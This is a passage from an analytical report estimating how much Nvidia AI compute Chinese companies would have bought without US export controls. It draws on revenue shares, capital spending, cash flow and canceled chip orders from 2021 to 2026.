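The share also depends on where Nvidia sent the invoice, which may not be where the chips ended up. Singapore is the clearest example. Gordon (2025) reported in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* that Nvidia billed $10.1 billion there in a single quarter of 2025 but almost always shipped the products elsewhere. American customers accounted for 99% of the controlled data-centre compute revenue billed to Singapore.

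### China's share over time

Company-wide figures are still useful for following the trend, because Nvidia's geographic tables do not separate data-centre products from the rest.

| Fiscal year | Total revenue ($bn) | From China ($bn) | China's share | Customers sorted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16.7 | 3.9 | 23% | Billing address |
| 2022 | 26.9 | 7.1 | 26% | Billing address |
| 2023 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 21% | Billing address |
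| 2024 | 60.9 | 12.3 | 20% | Headquarters |
| 2025 | 130.5 | 25.0 | 19% | Headquarters |
| 2026 | 215.9 | 19.7 | 9% | Headquarters |

The last three rows come from Nvidia's *Segment Information* for fiscal 2026. That year Nvidia began sorting customers by where they are headquartered, and it recalculated the figures for only the two previous years, so these rows are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

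The 26% is the highest figure in the table. China's share of data-centre revenue fell to a "mid-single-digit percentage" after the US tightened the rules in October 2023 (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*), although the table makes China's share appear to have held up well until 2025. The fall in data-centre share took one quarter, and Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* attributed it to the licensing requirements.

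Sales in that quarter, which ended in January 2024, are the most direct evidence of the controls' effect. Chinese customers accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's $18.4 billion in data-centre revenue, or $0.9 billion. At their earlier share, they would have bought $3.7 billion to $4.6 billion. The difference may exaggerate the lasting effect, because buyers had reason to order early before the rules changed and Nvidia had only begun to offer replacement products. Nvidia had predicted that growth in other regions would more than offset the decline (Fortune, 2023), and its total data-centre revenue rose 27% from the previous quarter.

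Sales to China recovered somewhat after Nvidia introduced the H20. In February 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that sales to China were half what they had been before the controls (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Nvidia says America's trade war with China is hurting revenue*). Huang must have meant China's share of Nvidia's sales, since revenue from China had more than tripled in dollars since fiscal 2022. Two months later, the US began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia shipped none to Chinese customers in the quarter to July, and Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) described data-centre chip sales to China in the following quarter as "essentially nil".

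This makes the $19.7 billion for fiscal 2026 hard to explain. Even if Chinese customers bought 30% of everything Nvidia sold outside its data-centre business, that would be only about $7 billion. H20s sold before the April ban explain some of the rest. Another part probably came from server makers headquartered in China, such as Lenovo, that resold the equipment in other countries. Nvidia cautions that the end customer and shipping destination may differ from the location of a customer's headquarters. The headquarters figures are therefore a poor guide to how many accelerators reached Chinese developers, and the 19% for fiscal 2025 probably overstates how well sales to China held up under the controls.

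### The calculation in dollars

The next table applies three possible shares to Nvidia's data-centre revenue, in billions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Data-centre revenue | At 10% | At 20% | At 25% | Actual Chinese purchases (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 3.0–3.8 |
| 2024 | 47.5 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 6.7–8.2 |
| 2025 | 115.2 | 11.5 | 23.0 | 28.8 | about 18 for 2025 and 2026 together |
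| 2026 | 193.7 | 19.4 | 38.7 | 48.4 | (included above) |
| Total | 371.5 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 28–30 |

The figures in the last column are estimates because Nvidia doesn't publish them. The fiscal 2023 figure is based on the assumption that China's share stayed within Kress's range. The fiscal 2024 figure is based on the same range for the first three quarters and 5% for the fourth. The $18 billion for the last two years is Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese customers paid for H20s. It excludes networking equipment, so actual purchases were probably a little higher.

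If China had accounted for 20% of Nvidia's sales, Chinese companies would have bought about $47 billion more from Nvidia than they did. The difference would be about $63 billion at a 25% share and only about $8 billion at 10%.

Almost all of the missing purchases fall after January 2024. The gap in fiscal 2023 is zero by construction, because the estimate of actual purchases uses the same range. Assuming a 20% share, the gap in fiscal 2024 is less than $3 billion, all of it from the final quarter.

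A 10% share is too low for the early years, since Chinese companies bought more than that even with the controls in place. It is plausible only for fiscal 2025 and 2026.

### The calculation in H100e

Converting the projections to compute requires multiplying China's share by an estimate of Nvidia's worldwide output in H100e. This assumes that Chinese buyers would have bought the same mix of chips at the same prices as everyone else, which is reasonable for a scenario in which the controls never existed.

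For fiscal 2026, the best starting point is IFP's estimate that Nvidia would sell 2.97 million Blackwell chips and 743,000 H100s. If each Blackwell chip is worth 2.5 H100e, like the B200, that makes 8.2 million H100e. IFP based its estimate on projected compute revenue of $154.7 billion, but the actual figure was $162.4 billion, so the output was probably closer to 8.6 million. (IFP's own conversion gives a higher total because it rates Blackwell chips partly on their 4-bit speed.)

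The estimate for fiscal 2025 is less certain. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter by all major designers has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If Nvidia's compute sales grew at the same rate, it sold about 3.4 million H100e in fiscal 2025. IFP used earlier Epoch AI data that imply only 2.1 million. That looks too low, because at that volume Nvidia would have charged about $49,000 per H100e, while IFP's own figures for the following year imply about $25,000 for an H100.

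The same earlier data imply that Nvidia had sold about 1.8 million H100e by the end of 2023. Splitting these sales roughly in proportion to each year's revenue, and adjusting for the H100's better value than the A100's, gives 1.3 million in fiscal 2024 and 0.3 million in fiscal 2023. An error in this split would make little difference, since the two years account for only an eighth of the total.

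| Fiscal year | Nvidia's output (million H100e) | At 10% | At 20% | At 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 2024 | 1.3 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 2025 | 3.4 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| 2026 | 8.6 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 2.15 |
| Total | 13.6 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

The total of 13.6 million is about two-thirds of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counted worldwide. That leaves a plausible 6.4 million for Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and chips from before 2022. With IFP's lower figure for fiscal 2025, the projection at a 20% share would be 2.5 million.

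Over the same four years, Chinese companies legally imported about 0.4 million H100e from Nvidia. By this projection, they would have bought about 1.0 million more at a 10% share, 2.3 million more at 20% and 3.0 million more at 25%. At 20%, they spent 37% of the projected dollars but received about 15% of the projected compute, because the H20 offered little processing speed for its price.

Calculating the shortfall from missing purchases also requires subtracting smuggled compute (about 0.4 million H100e in ChinaTalk's figures, after correction) and some or all of the rented compute (about 1.0 million).

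| China's share | Projected purchases | Minus legal imports and smuggled chips | Also minus all rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 million | 0.5 million | none |
| 20% | 2.7 million | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 25% | 3.4 million | 2.6 million | 1.6 million |

The second-to-last column assumes that Chinese companies would have rented as much compute abroad without the controls as they did with them, and the last column assumes that they would have rented none. If the share had been 10% throughout and purchases had replaced all rentals, the controls would have left Chinese developers with no shortfall in H100e, though they would still have paid more for their compute and had less choice over where to run it.

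The projections also contain a hidden assumption about supply. They take a share of what Nvidia actually sold, so every extra chip for China comes out of another customer's order. If Nvidia could have made the Chinese chips on top of its other sales, the right formula would be:

projected purchases = share ÷ (1 − share) × sales outside China

Nvidia sold about 13.2 million H100e outside China in these four years. At a 20% share, Chinese companies would then have bought 3.3 million H100e instead of 2.7 million, and at a 25% share, 4.4 million instead of 3.4 million. Which formula is more accurate depends on how many more chips Nvidia's suppliers could have produced.

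The projection covers four years ending in January 2026, shortly before ChinaTalk's count of Chinese holdings that spring. The projected total has grown quickly since then. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026. A 20% share of that would be $21.5 billion, more than Chinese customers spent on H20s in total. At fiscal 2026 prices, it would buy roughly 1 million H100e, over a third of the projection for all four years.

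### AMD and in-house chips

Projecting a constant share for AMD makes little sense because it had sold hardly any accelerators in China. ChinaTalk counts about 3,000 AMD chips sold there before October 2022, which together had less than 1% of the compute of the A100s that Nvidia sold. AMD's accelerators became much more competitive afterwards, so its earlier sales probably understate what Chinese companies would have bought from it.

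Nvidia's market share gives an upper limit on AMD's sales. Before the controls, Nvidia had 90% of China's market for AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. If AMD had taken all of the remaining 10%, its sales would have been a ninth of Nvidia's, or about 0.3 million H100e in the projection at 20%. At the ratio before 2022, they would have been less than 0.03 million. AMD's sales would probably have been in the lower half of that range, since Chinese designers would have had some of the 10% and a company that bought from AMD might have bought less from Nvidia. IFP leaves AMD out of its scenarios because AMD's sales are small.

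Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips don't belong in the calculation, although they are a much larger part of the world's compute. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. But Google and Amazon designed these chips for their own data centres and generally rented them out instead of selling them, and ChinaTalk notes that there are none in China. China's share of their sales before the controls was zero. A Chinese company could rent one abroad, but that would count as rented compute.

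Including other companies' chips would inflate the result from 2.7 million H100e to 4 million, which is 20% of the 20 million H100e worldwide. The dollar figures would also not be comparable, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values a TPU at what Google pays its suppliers, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit.

The reason for excluding TPUs is getting weaker because Google began selling them to outside customers such as Anthropic in 2026, but this hardly affects a projection that ends in January. In-house chips may still have affected the projection indirectly. When Google uses more TPUs, it needs fewer Nvidia chips, which leaves more for other buyers. Chinese companies could then have bought a larger share of what Nvidia sold without gaining a larger share of the world's compute.

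### Would the share have stayed constant?

The three years of billing data up to fiscal 2023 show no clear trend in China's share, which rose by three percentage points and then fell by five. The fall started before the controls. In August 2022, Nvidia reported that spending by the largest North American data-centre companies had nearly doubled while China slowed, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022). Nvidia also said that lockdowns had hurt its sales to end customers in China that year. A projection made in late 2022 could reasonably have used a lower share.

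What happened next favours a constant share. Quarterly revenue by billing address shows a dip and then a recovery:

| Period | China's share of all Nvidia revenue |
|---|---|
| February–July 2022 | 25% |
| August–October 2022 | 19% |
| November 2022–January 2023 | 16% |
| February–July 2023 | 21% |
| August–October 2023 | 22% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and demand for accelerators surged the following year, including in China. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the quarter to October 2023 shows that its total revenue had tripled in a year, from $5.9 billion to $18.1 billion, while revenue from China had grown three and a half times, from $1.1 billion to $4.0 billion. Kress's range for data centres also suggests that China kept its share, even though growth was strongest in the United States. The markets that lost share were mainly smaller ones, as customers outside the United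 States, Taiwan, China and Singapore went from 16% of revenue to 4%.

This is good evidence that Chinese demand could keep pace with a boom, but it covers only one year. Some customers may also have bought early because they expected tighter rules, which would make the 2023 share higher than it would have been without any controls.

There is much less evidence for the years that supply most of the projected compute. Fiscal 2026 alone accounts for 63% of it, and by then legal sales to China had almost stopped. Meanwhile, Nvidia's revenue from customers with US headquarters rose from $31.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to $149.6 billion in fiscal 2026, nearly five times as much. China's share of Nvidia's sales held when American customers were spending far less, but it might not have held as their spending grew this much.

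Huang's own estimate supports a constant share. In August 2025, Huang said that China could be a $50 billion opportunity for Nvidia that year if the company could offer competitive products there, as Gordon reported. That would be 21% of the total when added to the roughly $190 billion of data-centre products that Nvidia sold elsewhere in fiscal 2026. But Huang was campaigning for permission to sell in China and had an incentive to give a high number. He may also have done little more than apply the old share to new sales, in which case his estimate adds no independent evidence.

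A declining share seems at least as likely. If China's share had stayed at 20% through fiscal 2024, then fallen to 15% in fiscal 2025 and 10% in fiscal 2026, Chinese companies would have bought about 1.7 million H100e over the four years. That is 1 million fewer than with a constant 20%. Their spending would still have risen each year, from $9.5 billion in fiscal 2024 to $17 billion in fiscal 2025 and $19 billion in fiscal 2026.

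To keep a 20% share of Nvidia's data-centre sales, Chinese buyers would have had to spend almost $39 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with about $2 billion in fiscal 2022. Judging whether they could have afforded that requires data on their capital spending, not just Nvidia's sales.

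## What Chinese companies could afford

In 2025 Chinese companies spent at most about $65 billion on AI infrastructure of every kind, including buildings, power equipment and Chinese-made chips. A 20% share of Nvidia's sales would have cost $39 billion, more than half of that. But this spending may understate what Chinese companies could have afforded, because a company that cannot get chips has less reason to spend money on data centres.

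### Capital spending since 2021

The figures below are rounded from the companies' annual accounts. Alibaba's run from April to the following March.

| Year | Alibaba (bn yuan) | Tencent (bn yuan) | Baidu (bn yuan) | These three ($bn) | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 53 | 33 | 11 | 15 | 128 |
| 2022 | 34 | 18 | 8 | 9 | 151 |
| 2023 | 33 | 24 | 11 | 10 | 147 |
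| 2024 | 86 | 77 | 8 | 24 | 228 |

These totals include offices and warehouses as well as data centres, which matters most for Amazon. Even so, the four American companies spent more than eight times as much as the three Chinese ones in 2021, before the controls, and about seventeen times as much in 2022.

The controls explain little of the fall in Chinese spending in 2022, because they began only in October and Nvidia soon began selling the A800. Spending stayed low in 2023, although Chinese companies could legally buy the A800 and H800 for most of that year. A weak economy and Beijing's long campaign against large internet companies are more likely causes.

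Spending then rose quickly, as quarterly figures for the two largest listed companies show (in billions of yuan):

| Quarter | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 38.7 | 19.1 |
| July–September 2025 | 31.5 | 13.0 |
| April–June 2026 | 67.8 | 52.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 50.5 | 81.4 |

Tencent and Alibaba together spent almost $20 billion in the latest quarter. The four American companies expect to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, or about $180 billion a quarter, according to 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026). The Tencent figures come from its *Announcement of the Results* (2026) and Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* and *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). The Alibaba figures for 2026 come from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026), and those for 2025 follow from growth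 rates in that article and TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026).

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is private and publishes no accounts, so press reports are the only source for its budget. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that the company planned to spend more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion) that year, up from 160 billion in a preliminary plan. By September it was considering spending up to $70 billion, more than twice its 2025 total, according to *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (丁, 2026). That puts its 2025 spending below $35 billion.

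The broadest estimate is Rhodium Group's, reported in 鞭牛士's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Rhodium expects Chinese companies to invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, and puts American data-centre investment at about $800 billion. The Chinese figure may be too low, because ByteDance's $70 billion, Tencent's spending in the first nine months and Alibaba's in two quarters, as listed in the table, already add up to about 750 billion yuan. Rhodium may have assumed a smaller budget for ByteDance or left out some of these companies' spending abroad.

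China's state-owned telecom operators also build data centres. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom together made about 340 billion yuan of capital investments in 2021, but most of the money went into mobile and broadband networks, and they do not report spending on accelerators separately. Local governments publish even less about the data centres they fund. Adding the operators' full budgets to the internet companies' budgets would greatly overstate the money available for chips, so Rhodium's total is the better starting point.

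### From capital spending to compute

The amount of compute that a budget can buy depends on two other numbers:

compute = capital spending × share spent on accelerators ÷ price per H100e

The most suitable price is Nvidia's worldwide average. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia sold about 8.6 million H100e for $193.7 billion, or $22,500 per H100e including networking equipment. The chips alone cost about $19,000 per H100e.

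The prices Chinese companies actually paid are a poor guide to how much computing power they could have afforded without export controls, because they spent so much on chips with reduced capabilities. For example, CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and its parent company spent $1.63 billion on servers. These contained at least 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Together, those chips equal about 28,000 H100e, at a cost of $59,000 each. Half of the chips were H20s, which contributed only a sixth of the compute.

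The share spent on accelerators is harder to estimate. Nvidia's revenue from customers with American headquarters was $149.6 billion in fiscal 2026, equal to 39% of the roughly $380 billion in capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in 2025. This is only a rough guide, since the revenue includes sales to many other American customers and excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design themselves. The share should be somewhat higher for Rhodium's total, which covers only AI infrastructure and so excludes things like warehouses.

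The next table covers 2025, which nearly coincides with Nvidia's fiscal 2026. Rhodium's estimate implies that Chinese AI infrastructure spending was less than 466 billion yuan (about $65 billion) that year. The high case uses that limit, and the other two use lower figures because 2026 spending, which "more than" doubled, may have been well over twice the 2025 level.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
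| AI infrastructure spending | $50 billion | $60 billion | $65 billion |
| Share spent on accelerators | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| Spending on accelerators | $17.5 billion | $27 billion | $39 billion |
| Price per H100e | $25,000 | $22,500 | $19,000 |
| Compute | 0.7 million H100e | 1.2 million H100e | 2.1 million H100e |
| Share of Nvidia's output | 8% | 14% | 24% |

At a constant 20% share, Chinese companies would have bought 1.7 million H100e from Nvidia in fiscal 2026. Their actual budgets could have covered that only if all three assumptions were close to their high-case values. The middle case fits a declining share much better than a constant one. All three cases assume that companies spent their whole accelerator budget on Nvidia chips, and none on chips from AMD or Chinese designers.

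Other years give similar results. In Nvidia's fiscal 2025, which covers almost all of 2024, a 20% share of its data-centre sales would have cost $23 billion. Capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu totalled $24 billion that year, so ByteDance and public-sector buyers would have had to pay for a large part of the chips. For 2026, Rhodium's $139 billion and the middle assumptions give $63 billion for accelerators, or about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the rate of its latest quarter. Chinese budgets seem to have grown about as fast as Nvidia's sales since 2025.

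At 2025 prices, $63 billion would buy 2.8 million H100e, as much as ChinaTalk's count of all Chinese holdings in spring 2026. The real number would be lower because prices have risen. Alibaba said its spending rose partly because chip components became more expensive, and Tencent expects equipment to stay expensive through 2027.

### Spending held back by chip supply

All of these calculations use budgets that companies set while the controls were in force. Tencent provides the best evidence that a shortage of chips kept those budgets down.

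Tencent planned to put a low-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue into capital spending. It was on course in the first half of the year, when it spent 46.6 billion yuan, or 12.8% of revenue. In the third quarter its capital spending fell to 13 billion yuan, which was less than 7% of revenue and 24% less than a year earlier. It would have spent about 25 billion yuan that quarter if it had spent the same share of revenue as in the first half.

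Tencent then told investors that its full-year spending would be below its earlier guidance. Its president, Martin Lau, blamed a change in the supply of AI chips and said Tencent's strategy and expectations of AI use had not changed, according to Longport's *Tencent once again aims for 7 trillion*.

Tencent's cash payments in the same quarter were higher, at 20 billion yuan. iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves* attributes the difference to Tencent's typical 60-day delay in paying suppliers. The lower figure therefore better measures how much equipment arrived that quarter.

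Lau said that Tencent had enough chips for its own products and gave those products priority over cloud customers. Cloud revenue would have grown faster without the shortage, according to remarks by Lau that Sun reported for the business site TMTPost. Lau did not say whose rules had reduced the supply, and by the autumn, pressure from Beijing may have mattered at least as much as the US controls.

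According to CSIS, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that "Money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. 饶 reported that Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in November 2026 that changing rules on compute around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term target for computing capacity and its total investment. So the controls can reduce capital spending even at a company willing to lose cash on its data centres for another two years.

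Tencent's later spending supports its explanation that chip supply was the problem, although executives have an incentive to blame supply when they miss a target. A year after the 13 billion yuan quarter, the company spent more than six times as much. Part of the increase came from higher prices and from demand that did not exist in 2025, as Tencent's new office assistant, WorkBuddy, had become very popular. It still seems clear that Tencent could have spent much more in 2025 than it did.

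The controls also reduced how much computing power each yuan could buy. At Nvidia's worldwide price, Chinese customers could have bought 0.8 million H100e with the money they spent on H20s, instead of about 0.22 million. Removing the controls would therefore have added almost 0.6 million H100e even if no company had increased its budget.

Export controls can also raise spending for a while, because companies that fear a ban buy early. Part of the observed spending also went on Chinese chips that companies bought partly for political reasons. Feng reported that ByteDance had set aside a larger share of its 2026 budget for domestic chips, both to reduce geopolitical risk and to comply with Beijing's wishes. ByteDance had that money, but without the controls it might have spent some of it on something else.

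### How much more the large platforms could have paid

Chinese AI companies have tighter capital than their American rivals and "a smaller domestic profit pool" (Fortune, 2026), but the large platforms still had money to spare in 2025.

Free cash flow, the cash a business generates after paying for its capital spending, is a simple measure of this. For Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together it was minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with plus 170 billion a year earlier, according to 鞭牛士's account of the Rhodium report. The three companies could therefore have spent about $24 billion more in 2025 without borrowing. Adding that to the middle case gives:

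($60 billion + $24 billion) × 45% = $38 billion

That is almost exactly the cost of a 20% share. Spending that much would have left the three companies with no surplus for dividends, share buybacks or acquisitions, the same position they accepted in 2026.

Chinese companies could also have borrowed. In September 2026 ByteDance lined up a $29.6 billion loan after banks offered more than the $20 billion it had sought, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026). The interest rate was 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark dollar rate, compared with 0.85 on its previous offshore loans, TechNode reported. Spending 45% of the loan on accelerators at $22,500 per H100e would buy about 0.6 million H100e.

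ByteDance would probably have found lenders earlier too. It borrowed about $10.8 billion in 2024, when it was more profitable than in the first half of 2026. Its net profit margin fell from 26% in 2023 to 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026). It still made $20 billion in profit in that half-year, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

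By late 2026 Tencent and Alibaba had much less money to spare. Tencent's net cash fell from 147 billion yuan at the end of March to 58 billion at the end of June, although not all of that paid for data centres. Its free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter, according to Telecompaper's *Tencent Q3 revenues rise 8%*, and capital spending exceeded its adjusted operating profit of 68 billion yuan. Alibaba had a free cash outflow of 34 billion yuan in the same quarter. It had raised HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) in August by selling new shares, and it does not expect positive cash flow until the second half of 2028.

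American companies can borrow far more. According to 鞭牛士, the five largest cloud and internet companies in the United States took on a net $163 billion of debt in the first half of 2026. That is more than Rhodium expects all Chinese companies to invest in AI infrastructure in all of 2026. Chinese platforms could have afforded a constant share of Nvidia's sales in 2025, but they would probably have needed to borrow heavily to keep it through 2026. A 20% share of Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter alone comes to $21.5 billion.

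### AI revenue and the start-ups

People who argue that Chinese companies could not have afforded many more chips usually point to their low AI revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports annualised AI revenue of about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), $1 billion for Moonshot and $0.8 billion for MiniMax, compared with $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Estimates for DeepSeek range from $0.5 billion to $1 billion.

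This comparison is misleading for the platforms. As 张 points out in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, the figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover access to their models. Alibaba's cloud business reported 17.9 billion yuan of AI-related revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost $11 billion a year, more than four times the $2.4 billion in the comparison. The platforms can also pay for chips with profits from advertising, games and online shopping, so their AI revenue doesn't limit what they can spend, though it affects how much they want to invest.

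Start-ups have no such income. MiniMax and Z.ai spent two to three times their revenue, and more than half of that spending was on compute, according to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*. They depend on investors for the rest. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) from private investors in 2025, 鞭牛士 reported. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion). Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and other infrastructure between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, the $27 billion the four start-ups raised would have covered compute and infrastructure for about eight months.

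Until 2026, most Chinese start-ups would have been short of money with or without the controls. DeepSeek was an exception because its parent company is a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022. Only four other companies in China had that many, according to CSIS.

More chips would have brought in some extra revenue, as Lau's comments on Tencent's cloud business suggest, but probably not enough to change this. Chinese consumers pay less for chatbots, with 张 putting a Z.ai subscription at about 79 yuan ($12), compared with $20 for ChatGPT. Chinese developers also tend to publish their models for anyone to run, which lets other companies undercut them. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, Z.ai's share of the use of one of its own models fell from 88% to 22% in the 20 days after competitors began offering it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC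 2026* (2026) found that text services earn little revenue in China, although customers there do pay for generated video.

Start-ups rent much of their compute, so the platforms' capital spending already covers many of the chips that start-ups use. The start-ups' limited budgets therefore matter less for the national total, and adding them to the platforms' spending would count some chips twice.

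Government money is also difficult to include. State funds and related institutions provide about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI and 47% of direct investment in chips and servers, according to 鞭牛士. Much of the state money for chips and servers supports the development of Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's products. Without the controls, the government would have had less reason to provide that money, and it is unlikely to have given it to companies to buy American chips.

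### The CSIS argument that China might already lead

CSIS goes much further and sees reason to think that China might already be ahead in AI if the controls had never existed. It argues that leading Chinese firms were "spending nearly as much on data center capital expenditures" as American ones before the controls, and it also points to China's strength in AI patents and research papers.

The company accounts do not support the claim about spending. In 2021 Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had combined capital spending of $15 billion, against $128 billion for the four American companies. Even without Amazon, whose capital spending includes warehouses, the American total was $66 billion. ByteDance would have had to spend about $50 billion to close that smaller gap, and its revenue in 2021 was around $60 billion.

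Adding all the capital spending of China's three telecom operators, about $52 billion, to the Chinese total would be misleading, because it would count phone masts as data centres while leaving out American telecom companies. It would also bring the total to roughly the level of the three American companies, which is inconsistent with Nvidia's earlier sales. If Chinese customers accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, they bought at most a third as much as everyone else combined.

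Matching American spending in 2021 would not have been enough for Chinese companies to keep pace, because American data-centre investment has since grown to about $800 billion a year, almost six times Rhodium's estimate for China. Chinese platforms are already running down their cash at current spending levels, so it is hard to see how they could have paid for several times as much.

The argument is more convincing for a single company. In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI, while Tencent's capital spending was about $3.4 billion. Any of the large Chinese platforms could have paid for as much compute that year as one of the leading American start-ups. ByteDance still could, since it is considering spending $70 billion in 2026, well above Anthropic's current annual rate of about $40 billion.

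## Orders and stockpiles as evidence of demand

Orders are better evidence of how many chips Chinese companies wanted than budgets, which show only how many they could have paid for. Each order specifies a product, a quantity and usually a price. But most of the chips in the largest orders since 2023 never arrived, and some buyers ordered more than they expected to receive.

| Order | Ordered | Delivered (estimate) | Cancelled or still waiting |
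|---|---|---|---|
| A800s and other Nvidia chips, 2023 | $5 billion | Most of the $1 billion due in 2023 | Most of the $4 billion due in 2024 |
| H20s, early 2025 | 1.3 million | 400,000–500,000 | 800,000–900,000 |
| H200s, early 2026 | More than 2 million | 40,000–90,000 | More than 1.9 million |
| RTX PRO 5500s, autumn 2026 | More than 6 million | None by November | All |

### The rush for A800s and H800s

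In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips, about 100,000 A800s, for delivery that year, and another $4 billion worth for 2024. They hurried because they expected Washington to tighten the rules, which it did in October. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Nvidia might have to cancel more than $5 billion of Chinese orders for 2024.

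Most of the chips due in 2023 seem to have arrived, since ChinaTalk counts 121,077 A800s and 116,423 H800s delivered to all Chinese buyers. According to IFP, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the ban, so Chinese companies received about 17,000 a month. Including the A800s, they received roughly 20,000 H100e a month, or 240,000 a year, which is close to the 260,000 they would have received in fiscal 2024 with a constant 20% share of Nvidia's sales.

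At $10,000 per A800, the $4 billion due in 2024 would have bought about 126,000 H100e. That figure is much too low as a measure of the computing power Chinese companies lost to the October 2023 rules. They spent about $13 billion on H20s over the following year, even though the H20 was a far slower chip. The cancelled orders covered only what four companies had decided to buy by the summer of 2023, when few Chinese AI products had many users. Cancelled orders can therefore understate lost sales as well as overstate them.

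### H20 orders and the April 2025 ban

ChinaTalk counts 1.5 million H20s that reached China before the ban, but the orders were much larger. Just before the ban, IFP warned that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were about to receive more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, on top of roughly 1 million already in the country. If all of them had arrived, China would have had about 2.3 million H20s instead of 1.5 million, so some 800,000 were never delivered.

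Nvidia's accounts support a similar estimate. In the quarter to 27 April 2025, the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks before the licence requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next one. At $11,500 per chip, it sold about 400,000 H20s, and its actual and expected lost sales were about 900,000, equivalent to 137,000 H100e.

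The three amounts add up to $15.1 billion, close to the $16 billion of reported orders. This suggests that the orders were mostly genuine, since Nvidia was planning to make and ship about that many chips. The comparison is inexact because Nvidia's figures include other Chinese customers.

Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and for purchases it had promised its suppliers. The charge measures what the unsold chips and parts cost Nvidia, not what customers would have paid. Adding it to the $10.5 billion of lost sales would count many of the same chips twice.

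AMD expected the licence requirement to reduce its 2025 revenue by $1.5 billion, mainly from lost MI308 sales, and it also took an inventory charge of about $800 million. AMD doesn't publish the MI308's price, but if it was similar to the H20's, $1.5 billion would have bought about 130,000 chips. Each chip could provide at most 0.3 H100e under the 2023 limit, so the lost sales would come to less than 40,000 H100e.

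Washington reversed its ban on H20 sales in July 2025, but the chips still didn't arrive because Beijing was by then discouraging companies from buying them. The US controls clearly blocked the sales Nvidia lost between April and July, but they are a weaker explanation for the sales it failed to make later that year.

### H200 orders and deliveries

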